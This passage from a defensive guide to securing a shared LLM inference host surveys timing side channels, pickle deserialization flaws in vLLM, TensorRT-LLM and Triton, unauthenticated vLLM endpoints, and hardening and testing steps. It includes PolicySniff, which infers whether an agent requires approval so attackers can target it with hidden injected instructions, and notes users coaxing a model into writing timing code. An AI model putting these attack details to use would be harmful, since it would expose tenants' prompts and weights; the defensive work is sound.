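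Weiss and colleagues point out that such sharing is uncommon. Adiletta and Sunar's attack, which partly recovered access keys, needs a CUDA setting, off by default, that gives the processor and GPU a common memory. Gao and colleagues' attack needs the processor to look up the embeddings and both programs to share a copy of the model's data, for instance by opening the same file. If a model fits entirely on its GPUs, as the company's does, the embedding table normally stays there and neither attack works.

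If the CPU does the embedding lookups, a notebook user who can open the model file may be able to tell which embedding entries other people's prompts use. Operators therefore have a reason to restrict the files even of public models. They may currently leave those files readable by every account because anyone can download the weights.

Weiss and colleagues' own attack, published in September 2026, targets detokenization, the step that turns each output token back into text. The attack does not need a shared table. The server looks up the token's number in a second table, and the entry's position determines which part of the processor's cache the lookup disturbs.

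The attacker has to run on the same processor core as the server. Many processors run two threads on each core at once, a feature called simultaneous multithreading (SMT), and both threads share the core's smallest and fastest cache. The attacker also shares the tokenizer library's code with the server, as programs on one machine usually do, and uses it to detect when a lookup is about to happen. The attacker then measures all 64 sections of the small cache.

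An attacker can learn little about a token from a single measurement. The attacker sorts the measurements into 64 groups, so each one provides at most 6 bits about its token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. When the researchers tried to identify tokens from single measurements, they were right less than 1% of the time, so they trained a language model to translate whole sequences of groups into plausible text.

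In controlled tests on a laptop and a desktop, another language model judged that 57% to 87% of the reconstructed answers to general questions meant the same as the originals. This judge was lenient, and it counted as a success one reconstruction in which "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" had become "Cyanobacteria and fungi". Some of the reconstructions it accepted would therefore mislead an attacker about the subject.

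The attack also did worse in realistic use. For the first 32 tokens of an answer, the success rate was 61.6% in the matching controlled test but 30.1% against a live run of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. On a newer Intel processor, the success rate was 32% to 38%. These results come from personal computers with one user at a time, whereas a busy inference server would mix many users' tokens together.

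Profiling is quick if the attacker can send requests to the server. On the laptop, 250 requests to repeat chosen words took about six minutes, and 7,650 ordinary-looking requests gave nearly the same accuracy in about three hours. Restarting the server invalidates the profile because the table moves to other addresses. However, an attacker who has recorded both the profile and the victim's measurements can still decode earlier conversations.

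Turning off SMT blocks the attack but can reduce performance by 25% to 35%, according to Weiss and colleagues. Reserving a few whole cores for the server usually reduces performance less. Putting the co-tenant in a separate virtual machine does not solve the problem alone, because the host may run that machine on the other thread of the server's core. It does stop the co-tenant and the server from sharing library code, unless the host merges identical memory pages from different virtual machines to save space.

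### Testing guesses against the prefix cache

An attacker with only an account on the service can exploit the prefix cache, where an inference server keeps KV cache blocks for reuse, without running code on the host. They send a prompt that begins with a guess at the start of another user's prompt and measure the time until the first token arrives. If the other prompt began the same way, the server can skip that part of the computation and answer sooner.

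Chen and colleagues list three attacks of this kind: Early Bird, PromptPeek and InputSnatch. All three reveal whether the beginning of a prompt is in the cache. Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *PolicySniff* that Early Bird recovered parts of confidential system prompts, the instructions an operator puts before users' questions.

vLLM reuses only complete blocks, so by default an attacker's guess has to match all 16 tokens of a block. This is impractical for free text but easy for standard forms. If a clinic sends the model a form in which only the illness varies, and there are 60 possible illnesses, the attacker needs at most 60 requests to find out which ones are in the cache.

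Fixed text after the illness makes the difference easier to measure, because the server can reuse a block only if everything before it also matches. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter model took 0.58 seconds to process a prompt. If that prompt had 2,000 tokens, as in their examples, each block took about 4.6 milliseconds, which normal network variation could hide. A correct guess of the illness followed by 1,000 tokens of fixed text would save about 0.3 seconds, which is easy to detect.

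Each guess gives only one clean measurement, because the attacker's own request puts the guessed text into the cache. A second attempt would be fast even if no other user had ever sent that text. To test the guess again, the attacker has to either wait for the server to discard the cached blocks or use another account on a different server.

Operators can prevent these tests by giving each tenant a separate cache or a salt, which is a secret value that the server mixes into the identifiers of cached blocks. Two tenants who send the same text then get different identifiers, so neither can reuse the other's blocks. vLLM accepts an optional salt with each request. The operator's own software should assign the salt according to the customer's account. If customers could choose it, an attacker who learned another tenant's salt could test guesses against that tenant's prompts.

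Both remedies require extra memory and computation when tenants use the same text. With the 80-layer model from the first section, a 2,000-token system prompt takes up 655 MB of KV cache. Ten tenants can share that one copy, but if each has a different salt, the server has to process the prompt ten times and store 6.55 GB. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Chu and colleagues to share only selected parts of the cache, which could avoid much of this duplication if the software can reliably distinguish public text from private text.

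A salt protects less than a separate cache because tenants still share a pool of blocks. A tenant whose cached text disappears unusually fast can tell that others are busy, though not what they are writing. Users within a tenant can still test guesses about one another's text, unless each user has their own salt.

Operators who want to keep sharing the cache could instead delay fast answers until they take as long as an uncached prompt would. This still saves computation but gives up the shorter wait, which is one of the main reasons for having the cache.

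### Time slices, MIG instances and neighbouring GPUs

TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, presented at USENIX Security 2026, times the victim's turns on a time-sliced GPU and does not depend on a cache. The attacker runs an empty loop that is slightly too long for one turn, so the time it takes to finish includes one of the victim's turns. The lengths of the victim's turns form a pattern.

Kim and colleagues used such patterns to tell which of 20 neural networks a victim was training and which of 200 websites a victim was opening in Chrome. Their F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 94.4% for the networks, and they identified the right website 92.8% of the time. The attack also worked under MPS. However, the attacker has to profile every candidate beforehand, and interference from other programs lowered the F1 score for the networks to as little as 50.2% when the number of background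 programs varied a lot. The attack did not recover prompts or weights.

PolicySniff uses the same method to learn how an operator has configured an AI agent. An agent's system prompt may tell it to ask for approval before a risky action or to go ahead without asking. An attacker who knows which agents don't ask could target those with malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents.

The leak comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts, for each token. The approval rule influences which experts the model uses for the rest of the text. Some software runs each expert separately, so the computation time varies with the experts used. On an A100, Fu and colleagues identified the setting in 94.2% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

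This attack requires very favourable conditions. The attacker has to profile both settings on exactly the same task, know the order of the victim's requests and average two of them, and no third program can be running on the GPU. The victim's median response time rose from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would notice. When the attacker measured less often, the victim took 3.8 seconds to respond and accuracy fell to 62.5%.

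A timing program in a neighbouring MIG instance detected nothing in these tests, which supports the choice of MIG for the notebook users. But MIG does not close every channel. *Behind Bars*, another attack from USENIX Security 2026, cited by Fu and colleagues, identifies the language model running in a different MIG instance despite the separate cache partitions. The attacker has to profile the candidate models, but can take enough repeated measurements because the victim runs the same model all day.

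Fu and colleagues also sent data between two MIG instances through the card's power consumption. A cooperating program in one instance alternated between heavy work and rest in half-second intervals, and an ordinary user in the other read the power figures for the whole card. All 25,920 bits arrived correctly. At two bits per second, a program that an attacker planted in the victim's software could send a 100-byte access key in about seven minutes.

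Tenants who each have a whole GPU can still affect one another, because their GPUs may share host memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program on one GPU that timed reads of its own data in host memory. A read normally took 845 nanoseconds. It took 336 nanoseconds longer when a second GPU was writing through the same memory controller, the hardware that connects a processor to its memory, but only 0.3 nanoseconds longer when the second GPU used a different controller.

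The attacker could estimate the length of a language model's answer from the length of each slowdown. After the attacker profiled an earlier run of the same model, the estimates ranked answers by length almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This figure covers only runs in which the attacker could tell where each request began and ended. With the three larger models, the attacker could do this in six of nine runs, but not when requests overlapped or followed each other within a second. The attacker could sometimes also tell whether a model had refused a request, if the model's refusals were short.

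The leak requires the victim to write to host memory continuously, at about 2 GB per second or more. This can happen when a model is too large for its GPU and the server keeps part of it in host memory. Song and colleagues detected nothing from a vLLM server that stored its KV cache in host memory with an add-on called LMCache, probably because the server wrote in short bursts. They showed that the leak works between containers and between user accounts. A virtual machine probably wouldn't block it either, since its memory traffic goes through the same controller.

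On one workstation, the signal disappeared when the researchers turned off the IOMMU and returned when they turned it back on. Operators should leave it on anyway, because it makes Rowhammer takeovers harder, and those are far worse than revealing the length of an answer.

### What the attacks require

| Attack | Where the attacker runs code | Profiling | Repetition | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
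| SparLeak | On the same unpartitioned GPU | 5,000 questions and at least 2,000 answers | None, but every prompt must begin with the same public text | Topic of a question, much of the answer |
| Detokenization | On the same processor core | 250 special requests or 7,650 ordinary ones | None | Rough text of the answer |
| Prefix-cache timing | Nowhere on the host | Usual response times | One request per guess | Whether someone sent the guessed text |
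| TIMESLICE-SANDWICH | On the same GPU, with time-slicing or MPS | Every candidate network or website | Training repeats its steps anyway | Which network or website |
| PolicySniff | On the same GPU or MIG instance | Both settings on the exact task | Two requests | One setting of an agent |
| Memory traffic between GPUs | On another GPU with the same memory controller | An earlier run of the same model | None, but requests must be a few seconds apart | Length of an answer, sometimes a refusal |

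Prefix-cache timing is the easiest attack to carry out, because the attacker does not need to be on the host and needs little profiling. Only SparLeak and the detokenization attack recover text that the attacker could not have guessed, and both require the attacker to be on exactly the right piece of hardware.

### Are these only laboratory results?

A sceptical operator could object that researchers chose the conditions in all these experiments. They often controlled both the victim and the attacker, knew which model was running and kept other work off the machine. The attacks worked less well whenever the conditions were more realistic, as with OpenClaw, the varying background programs and the vLLM server with LMCache.

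An attacker can also learn little from a highly accurate attack when the secret is rare. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, the attacker distinguished refusals from answers with a balanced accuracy of 82%. Suppose the attack correctly identifies 82% of refusals and 82% of answers, and the model refuses 2% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the attacker correctly flags about 16 of the 20 refusals but also wrongly flags about 176 answers as refusals, so fewer than one in ten flags is correct.

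But some of these difficulties are temporary. Rowhammer on GPUs looked like a minor problem until researchers found better attack patterns, and timing attacks could improve in the same way. An attacker also may not need to be right every time. A competitor who learns the subjects of half a law firm's prompts has learned a lot, even if no single reconstruction is reliable.

According to Kim and colleagues, NVIDIA acknowledged their findings on the time-slicing attack but said that such leaks are hard to remove entirely without a large loss of performance. It advised users with very sensitive data to use MIG or confidential computing, so that untrusted programs do not share their GPU.

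Most operators should fix flaws in drivers, kernels and container software before addressing timing attacks. A driver flaw may give an attacker all the weights and prompts, while a timing attack gives uncertain information about a few of them. The order changes for a service that handles medical or legal questions and sells space on the same GPU to strangers, because even the topic of a prompt is confidential and patching the software does not remove the timing leak.

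### What each defence removes

| Defence | What it removes | Examples | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | The shared resource | MIG, reserved processor cores, separate prefix caches | Leaks through anything outside the partition, such as power |
| Padding | The connection between the secret and the visible pattern | Ordinary attention, constant memory traffic | Patterns that the padding does not cover |
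| Noise | Some of the attacker's precision | Random token choices, less precise timers | A weaker signal |
| Dedicated hardware | The attacker's access to the same hardware | A whole GPU, a separate host | Shared processor and memory with a whole GPU, the service's public interface with a separate host |

Partitioning is usually the most worthwhile defense because it works even against unpublished attacks, as long as they use the resource that the operator has divided. Splitting a cache, for example, does nothing against TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, which measures turns on the GPU. Partitioning also leaves some capacity idle.

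Padding makes all requests look alike by adding unnecessary work. Song and colleagues had the victim keep using 256 MiB of host memory whatever it was doing. Even after retraining under this defence, an attacker's accuracy fell from 96% to 47%, no better than guessing. Song and colleagues did not measure how much the extra traffic would slow a real server. Fu and colleagues tested padding on a programmable chip that replayed a model's use of its experts, and the padding more than doubled the chip's active time.

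Noise is a poor defence for secrets that stay the same. An attacker who averages n independent measurements reduces the random error by a factor of √n, so ten times as much noise requires a hundred times as many measurements. The attacker can easily collect these if the secret is a system prompt that the server uses thousands of times a day. Noise is more useful for protecting a prompt that a user sends once. Kim and colleagues expect attackers to get around less precise timers by finding other ways to measure time.

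Sometimes the operator can stop the model's computation from depending on the secret. Fu and colleagues moved the approval rule from the agent's prompt to a separate program that checked each action after the model had proposed it. The model then did the same work under both settings, and the attack failed. However, the program was already given each action's type and whether the user had authorised it, and this information is often unclear in real agents.

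### Timing leaks on the example host

Only the company runs programs on the six GPUs that serve its model, so SparLeak, TIMESLICE-SANDWICH and PolicySniff cannot reach the model. The company should keep other tenants' jobs off those GPUs, even when they have spare capacity. The remaining risks come from the processor, the host's memory and the prefix cache.

The company should reserve whole processor cores for the server and give each virtual machine its own cores. It should also turn off the merging of identical memory pages between virtual machines. The model-written code needs the most care, even though it has no GPU, because a user who persuades the model to write a timing program can run it on the host and also send the requests needed for profiling. Separate cores prevent the detokenization attack, and deleting each microVM after a few minutes leaves less time for any other measurement.

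The customer's GPU will probably share a memory controller with some of the company's GPUs. Eight-GPU hosts usually have two processors with four GPUs attached to each, and a model that uses six GPUs needs some on both. Sharing the controller matters little as long as the whole model fits in GPU memory and the server does not write to host memory continuously. If the company later moves part of the model to host memory, it should reconsider whether to give the customer a separate host.

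MIG protects the two notebook users from each other's time slices, but they still share a virtual machine and its processor cores. If they need to keep their prompts private from each other, the company should give them separate virtual machines with separate cores. It should also keep whole-card power readings for shared cards within its own monitoring system, where tenants cannot read them.

The company should assign each outside customer of its model a separate salt for the prefix cache. Its own staff can share a salt if they are allowed to see each other's work. A department that handles personnel or medical files should have its own salt, even though the server then has to process and store the common system prompt again for that department.

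## Restricting the server's sockets, endpoints and files

Tenants moved into virtual machines no longer share the host's kernel, but they are still on its network. A socket that listens on every network interface usually also listens on the one that connects the host to its virtual machines. The customer on the seventh GPU may therefore be able to send data to the company's inference server without escaping the virtual machine. Programs that stay on the host, such as the telemetry exporter, can also reach sockets on the machine's internal address and any shared memory or files whose permissions allow it.

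### Why sending a message can mean running code

The internal channels in inference servers come from software written for jobs that have a machine or a whole cluster to themselves. A typical example is PyTorch's torch.distributed, which, according to vLLM, accepts connections from anywhere, sends messages unencrypted and has no authorisation, for speed. This is reasonable where one user owns everything, because anyone who can reach the sockets already controls the job. Ray, a framework for running Python programs across several machines, is built on the same assumption, and anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on all of its machines. When vLLM runs across such a cluster, it copies nearly all of its main process's environment variables to the workers by default, so an access key meant for one machine can end up on every machine.

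A process that receives a message has to rebuild the original objects from bytes, which is called deserialization. In a format such as JSON, the bytes can describe only data, such as numbers, text and lists, whereas in Python's pickle format they are instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can make the decoder import and call a function. Programmers can therefore send almost any Python object, however complicated, without first defining a format for it.

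Whoever writes a pickle can choose a function that runs while the receiver decodes it. The function runs with the receiver's permissions, so inspecting the decoded object afterwards is too late. If a server decodes pickles from anyone who connects to its socket, any program that can connect can run code under the server's account and copy the weights.

### How the same mistake spread between servers

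Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, found this flaw in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its language models. Llama Stack received ZeroMQ messages with a convenience function that unpickles whatever arrives, and it did not check who sent them. Oligo then found nearly identical code in several other servers and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

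The vulnerability spread through copied code. SGLang, another open-source inference server, has a vulnerable file that begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and the Modular Max server borrowed from both. Their developers copied the communication code for its speed and also inherited its assumption that senders could be trusted.

| Server | Flaw | Response, according to Oligo |
|---|---|---|
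| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON instead of pickle |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | A new default engine without the vulnerable code |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Authentication of messages |
| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | msgpack, a data format, instead of pickle |
| SGLang | No CVE number | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve, a research project at Microsoft | No CVE number | None |

SGLang's developers may have finished their repairs since Oligo wrote this, so an operator should check the version in use. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, identifying them by the bytes they send when a connection opens. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so this count is a poor measure of how many inference servers are exposed. Oligo says only that some of the sockets clearly belonged to production inference servers.

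Replacing pickle, as Meta and Modular did, removes the cause of the problem. vLLM's change was more limited. Its new engine still sends pickled messages to its workers through shared memory and a local socket, so access to those channels on the host still matters.

### TensorRT-LLM's message authentication

NVIDIA chose to keep pickle in TensorRT-LLM and control who could send pickled data. The first flaw, CVE-2025-23254, let an attacker run code "by local access to the TRTLLM server" (GCVE, 2025) and affected all versions before 0.18.2. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting tensorrt-llm package, versions [,0.18.2)* (2025) locates the flaw in ZeroMqQueue, the code that passes messages between the server's processes. NVIDIA rated its severity 8.8, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025).

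The fix uses a hash-based message authentication code (HMAC). The server's processes share a secret key, and the sender attaches a tag to each message:

tag = HMAC(key, message).

The receiver recalculates the tag from the message and its own copy of the key, and decodes the message only if the two tags match. An attacker who can reach the socket but does not have the key cannot produce a valid tag, so this check keeps out other machines, virtual machines and ordinary accounts on the host as long as the key stays secret. The tag does not encrypt the message, so a program that can read the traffic can still read the prompts.

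Making every channel use the key took much longer. In April 2026, about a year after the first fix, NVIDIA included a change titled "Enforce HMAC key requirement in the codebase" in pre-release 1.3.0rc13. The July notes for 1.3.0rc23 list another change that raises an error to enforce HMAC. NVIDIA calls HMAC encryption, but it only authenticates messages. The titles suggest that parts of the server could still run without authentication in the meantime.

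The old mistake also reappeared in new components. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24220* (2026) describes unauthorised ZeroMQ deserialization in TensorRT-LLM's image and video generation server, in versions up to 1.3.0rc11. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that fixing one channel in a product also fixes the others.

### A list of objects that the decoder may load

The May 2026 flaws led NVIDIA to restrict message contents as well. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in TensorRT-LLM* (2026) lists four flaws in that update, including the two deserialization flaws whose scores NVIDIA and NIST disagree on. Corgea traced the fix for one of them, CVE-2026-24142, in the public code. During reinforcement learning, a training program can send the server references to new weights. Before the fix, the server decoded these references as ordinary pickles.

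NVIDIA replaced the decoder with a restricted one. Whenever a pickle names a function or class, the new decoder checks the name against a list and rejects it if it is not there. This check needs no secret, so it can stop even an attacker who has the HMAC key. But every function on the list has to be harmless with any arguments the attacker chooses, and in combination with all the others.

The first list was much too broad. It accepted every module whose name began with "torch", including all of PyTorch, a large library with functions that can load files and compile code. NVIDIA later replaced this rule with an explicit list of the classes and data types the server needs. The server also checks that the decoded result is a list, but only after decoding, so the check cannot stop code that runs during decoding.

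In July, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-24233, in the restricted decoder for model weights. According to the CVE Program, it affects versions up to 1.3.0rc14 and has a severity score of 8.4. NVIDIA has not said how an attacker gets past the restriction, but the most likely route is a malicious model file, which message authentication would not stop.

### Why a shared secret cannot separate one user's processes

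Message authentication offers little protection against CVE-2026-47472, the same-user flaw from July, because a program running under the server account can usually obtain the key. It can read the key from another process's environment variables or, unless the operator has restricted access, from that process's memory. Every process that signs or checks messages must have the key in memory.

A longer key or a stronger HMAC would not help, because the attacker copies the key instead of guessing it. NVIDIA did try to hide the key better. The notes for 1.3.0rc17 list a change that passes it "through file descriptor", a handle to an open file or pipe that one process can give directly to another. Before that, the key was presumably passed in a way that was easier to read, such as in an environment variable. NVIDIA then reversed the change, according to the same notes. The entry for the reversal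 cites a different bug number, so the change had probably broken something.

Even if NVIDIA restores it, the change will only make the key harder to find. To keep the key from an untrusted program, the operator has to run that program under another account or in a container from which it cannot see the server's processes. vLLM's advice for keeping keys from Ray workers is similar, but it includes the suggestion to mount Linux's process directory with the hidepid=2 option to stop processes of the same user from reading one another's environment variables. That option hides only other users' processes, so it helps against the exporter but does not separate processes that share an account.

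| Flaw | What the fix stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23254 (2025) | Messages from programs without the key | Programs that can read the key |
| CVE-2026-24142 (May 2026) | Pickles that call functions outside the list | Mistakes in the list or the decoder |
| CVE-2026-24233 (July 2026) | The disclosed way around the decoder's restriction | Other ways around it |
| CVE-2026-47472 (July 2026) | Unclear, because NVIDIA has not described the fix | Anything the server account may already do |

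### Which TensorRT-LLM version to run

In its *Security Bulletin* (2026), NVIDIA tells operators to install version 1.2.1 for the May flaws, but that version has neither July fix. The CVE Program lists every version up to 1.3.0rc16 as affected by CVE-2026-47472, including 1.2.1, which NVIDIA offers as a normal release (*tensorrt-llm 1.2.1*). The CVE records list no fixed version for either July flaw, but based on their affected ranges, the first unaffected versions are 1.3.0rc15 for the decoder and 1.3.0rc17 for the IPC layer.

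Version 1.3.0rc17 may not contain the fix for CVE-2026-47472, because the title and timing of the reversed change suggest that it was meant to be that fix. Later pre-releases are more secure but not more stable. In the notes for 1.3.0rc24, NVIDIA warns of severe accuracy loss in some models and start-up failures in others.

If the company in the example uses TensorRT-LLM, it could stay on 1.2.1 until a finished release contains both fixes, provided that only the server runs under the server account and the server loads only the company's own weights. The first condition means that only someone who has already taken over the server account could use CVE-2026-47472. To load models from public websites, the company would need the repaired decoder, or files in a format such as safetensors, which stores weights without instructions for building objects.

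Corgea notes that companies often build TensorRT-LLM into a container image. Upgrading the package on the host or in the application's source code leaves the old copy in the image, so an assessor should check the version inside the running container.

### Triton's shared-memory flaws

The server's public interface can also expose an internal channel. In August 2025, Wiz disclosed three chained flaws (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) in Triton, NVIDIA's general-purpose inference server. Triton can run models written in Python in a separate process and exchanges data with that process through a region of shared memory. The region has a long random name that outsiders are not supposed to know.

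Wiz found that an oversized request could cause an error message containing the name of one of Triton's internal shared memory regions. Triton also has a public feature that lets clients on the same host register their own shared memory with the server to avoid copying large inputs. The server did not check whether the region belonged to the client or was internal to Triton. An attacker could therefore register the internal region by name, then read and alter its data through ordinary requests. Wiz concluded that this could lead to control of the server.

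File permissions on the shared memory could not stop the attack, because Triton itself opened the region on the attacker's behalf. The attacker only had to send requests and did not need local access. NVIDIA fixed the three flaws in release 25.07. Only clients on the same host can use shared memory legitimately, so operators without such clients should also block requests to register it.

Release 25.07 is out of date. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) for Triton recommends release 26.03 or later for flaws disclosed in May 2026, and AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) reports a further update.

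### What vLLM's API key leaves open

Operators who set an API key in vLLM may believe that nobody can use the server without it. The key protects only paths that begin with certain prefixes, mainly /v1, /v2 and /inference. As of September 2026, vLLM's security guide lists many others on the same port that need no key:

| Path or port | What a caller can do without the key |
|---|---|
| /invocations, /pooling, /classify, /score, /rerank, /generative_scoring | Run the model |
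| /pause, /abort_requests, /scale_elastic_ep | Stop or disrupt the service |
| /update_weights | Change the model's weights |
| /tokenize, /version, /load | Use some processor time and learn about the server |
| /collective_rpc, in development mode only | Call internal functions of the engine |
| The gRPC port, if the operator turns it on | Run the model, pause it, or start a weight update that the operator has configured |

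The available paths depend on the model and settings. The most serious problem for access control is /invocations, because it gives the same access to the model as the protected paths. vLLM provides it for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service. The guide lists /inference/v1/generate both as protected and as a way around the key, so an operator who has enabled that path should test whether it requires the key.

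The gRPC port is a second interface for programs that exchange compact binary messages. It has no authentication or encryption and listens on the same network address as the web interface. If the web interface accepts connections from the whole company, so does the gRPC port.

Anyone with the key can use every path it protects. If the operator allows it, one of these paths loads adapters, which are small sets of additional weights for the model. A customer given a key to ask ordinary questions could then change how the model behaves. vLLM turns this feature off by default and recommends that only trusted administrators have access to it.

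vLLM can also load plugins that create their own paths, and nothing stops a plugin from taking over an existing path such as /v1/chat/completions. vLLM loads these plugins only if the operator names them. Other plugins, which run inside the workers, load by default whenever they are installed, so the operator should name the permitted ones.

### Hardening the example host

The company should work from the inside outwards, because each step depends on the ones before it. For example, a firewall rule that lets the proxy connect to the server is of little use if an attacker's program runs under the proxy's account.

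1. **Separate accounts.** The server, the proxy in front of it and the telemetry exporter each need their own account, and nobody should log in to any of them. The kernel compares accounts by number, so two containers whose programs run as user 1000 can count as the same user even if the names differ. The company should give each container a different range of numbers. Splitting vLLM's own processes across accounts would achieve little here, because they decode one another's pickles anyway.

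2. **Private namespaces.** The server should run in a container with its own IPC, process and network namespaces, and its own directory for temporary files, where vLLM puts the workers' local socket. It needs a larger shared-memory limit instead of access to the host's. The private network namespace matters most for the internal sockets. On an ordinary host, every account can connect to services on 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to reach itself. With a separate network namespace, this address inside the container leads only to the container, so the exporter can no longer connect to the server's thirteen internal sockets.

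3. **Bound addresses.** The company should set vLLM's host address to a specific one and leave the gRPC port off. vLLM's separate ports for KV cache transfer and for coordinating copies of the model already use 127.0.0.1 by default. The TCPStore, through which torch.distributed's processes find one another, listens on every interface by default, even when vLLM runs on a single host. That socket needs a firewall.

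4. **Firewall rules.** The firewall should reject every incoming connection to the server's container except those from the proxy to the web port. Blocking known dangerous ports is not enough, because some port numbers change at every start. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes an older vLLM flaw of this kind. When vLLM ran on several machines, it opened a ZeroMQ socket on a random port and on all interfaces. The leaked data was of no use to an attacker, but a client that connected many times without reading its messages could slow or block the server. The rules also have to cover the virtual machines' network, which administrators easily overlook because it never leaves the host.

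5. **A proxy with a list of permitted paths.** Customers should be able to reach only the paths they need, such as /v1/chat/completions and /v1/models. The proxy should match these paths exactly and refuse everything else, including paths that a future version adds.

6. **File permissions.** The weight files should belong to an administrator's account, and the server should be able to read but not change them. An attacker who takes over the server can then still copy the weights but cannot plant altered ones for the next start. vLLM has to write to its cache directories, so only the server account should have access to those. Most are under .cache/vllm in the account's home directory, but Triton, the GPU compiler that shares its name with NVIDIA's server, uses a separate directory if the operator turns off vLLM's compile cache.

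The proxy also has to check the contents of each request, because a harmful request can use a permitted path. By default, vLLM allows up to 16,384 separate answers per request. The guide suggests a limit such as 64 for public services. Users can also send an image as a web address, which the server fetches. A user could give it an internal address, such as the one where a cloud machine gets its credentials. The company should let the server fetch media only from named websites and turn off redirects, which could lead from a permitted website to an internal address.

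Customers can also attach an identifier to an image so that the server can recognise it later without re-examining it. If two customers use the same identifier for different images, vLLM treats them as the same image, and the second customer receives answers based on the first customer's image. A customer who guesses another's identifier can exploit this. The cache salt prevents customers from sharing KV cache blocks, but vLLM's documentation describes two other caches that use these identifiers and doesn't state whether the salt covers them. The proxy should therefore remove the identifiers that customers send. vLLM then identifies each image from its contents, which is safe but takes a little longer. The proxy should also add each customer's salt.

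Model-written code needs stricter network limits than the other tenants. vLLM's demonstration tool runs such code in a container without isolating it from the network, so the code may be able to reach the local network or an exposed torch.distributed socket. On the example host, the microVM that runs this code should have no network connection, only a channel through which the company's software sends in the code and collects the result. If the code has to download something, it should go through a proxy that allows connections only to specified addresses.

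### Testing each step

The assessor should run each test before and after the change. If a connection already fails before the change, the test may be aimed at the wrong address, and a failure afterwards doesn't show that the change blocked it.

| Step | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | From the exporter's account, try to read a server process's environment variables | Linux refuses |
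| Namespaces | From the exporter's container, look for the server's shared memory and connect to its internal ports on 127.0.0.1 | No shared memory, no connection |
| Addresses | Inside the server's container, list all listening sockets | Every socket has a known purpose, and the firewall covers any that listen on all interfaces |
| Firewall | From each virtual machine and the office network, try all 65,535 TCP ports on the host and the server's container | Only the ports that the company has opened on purpose answer |
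| Proxy | Through the proxy, request /version, /is_paused and /invocations, with and without a valid key | The proxy refuses every request |
| Files | From the exporter's account, try to read a weight file and to create a file in the cache directory | Both attempts fail |

The assessor has to test the firewall from outside the host. Docker adds its own rules for the ports it opens to the network, and these can take effect before the administrator's rules. The rules listed on the host may therefore look correct while the port is open. When testing the proxy, the assessor should choose paths that only return information or run the model, because a request to /pause would stop the service if the proxy let it through.

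The scan from the customer's virtual machine also shows whether the customer can reach a socket that decodes pickles, which the published severity scores do not show.

The company should repeat the tests after every upgrade, since an upgrade can add paths, change default addresses or open new sockets. For example, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24229* (2026) describes an internal web server in TensorRT-LLM, used when separate workers handle prefill and decode, that let callers read, write or delete the cluster's state without authentication. The flaw affected versions up to 1.3.0rc16. The next pre-release restricted a component called "HTTP cluster storage" to the internal address, which looks like the fix. Without a private network namespace, every account on the host could still connect to that address.

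## Protecting prompts and weights from administrators and physical access

The two administrators of the example host set its firewall rules and file permissions, and either one can remove them. An administrator who becomes root can also read the inference server's memory, copy its secret keys or load new code into the kernel. Linux can enforce a rule that denies root access to the weight files, but root can usually change that rule. An intruder who steals an administrator's password or laptop gets the same power.

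RAND, a US research organisation, sorts the attackers who might steal model weights into five classes in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Insiders and criminal syndicates are in the third class. Attackers in the two classes above can also recruit an insider or break into an administrator's computer, so an operator who worries about states also has to worry about administrators.

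### Narrowing root access

Administrators rarely need root access for a whole day, so the company can replace their permanent root rights with temporary ones that a separate system grants for a single task. A stolen password alone is then no longer enough to become root. The time limit does little to protect the weights once an attacker has root, because copying even a very large model can take less than 20 minutes.

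The company can also require a second person to approve each request. The approval check has to run on another machine with different administrators, because anyone with root on the host could switch off a check that runs there. The second person also needs something specific to judge, such as a command that restarts the server. If they approve an hour in an unrestricted root shell, they approve whatever their colleague types. Approval fails if the two people collude or if the second one agrees out of habit.

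Recording administrators' sessions may deter theft and helps investigators, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying a file. Anyone with root access can disable a recorder on the host, so administrators should have to connect through a separate gateway that records their sessions.

The strictest measure is to remove interactive login from the host. The company then builds the host's software from a reviewed configuration and replaces the whole image to make any change. An administrator who wants to read the weights has to get a malicious change past a reviewer. Repairs take longer, because nobody can log in to find out why a GPU has stopped responding.

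Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard through which administrators can restart the machine and load another operating system. If the company leaves this controller outside the approval process, an administrator can use it to get around all the other measures.

These measures work only within the company's own organisation, so a company that rents its host cannot impose them on the cloud provider's staff. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that a provider who controls the hypervisor can read a model's weights and its users' text whatever protections the application has. Cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data would prevent this, but they require 100 to 10,000 times as much computation.

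### How confidential computing releases a key

Confidential computing uses features of the processor and GPU to encrypt a workload's memory and isolate it from the host's owner. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a separation of roles in which one party runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

To protect its weights this way, the company stores them on disk in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on a key server that the host's administrators do not control. The inference server then gets the key in six steps:

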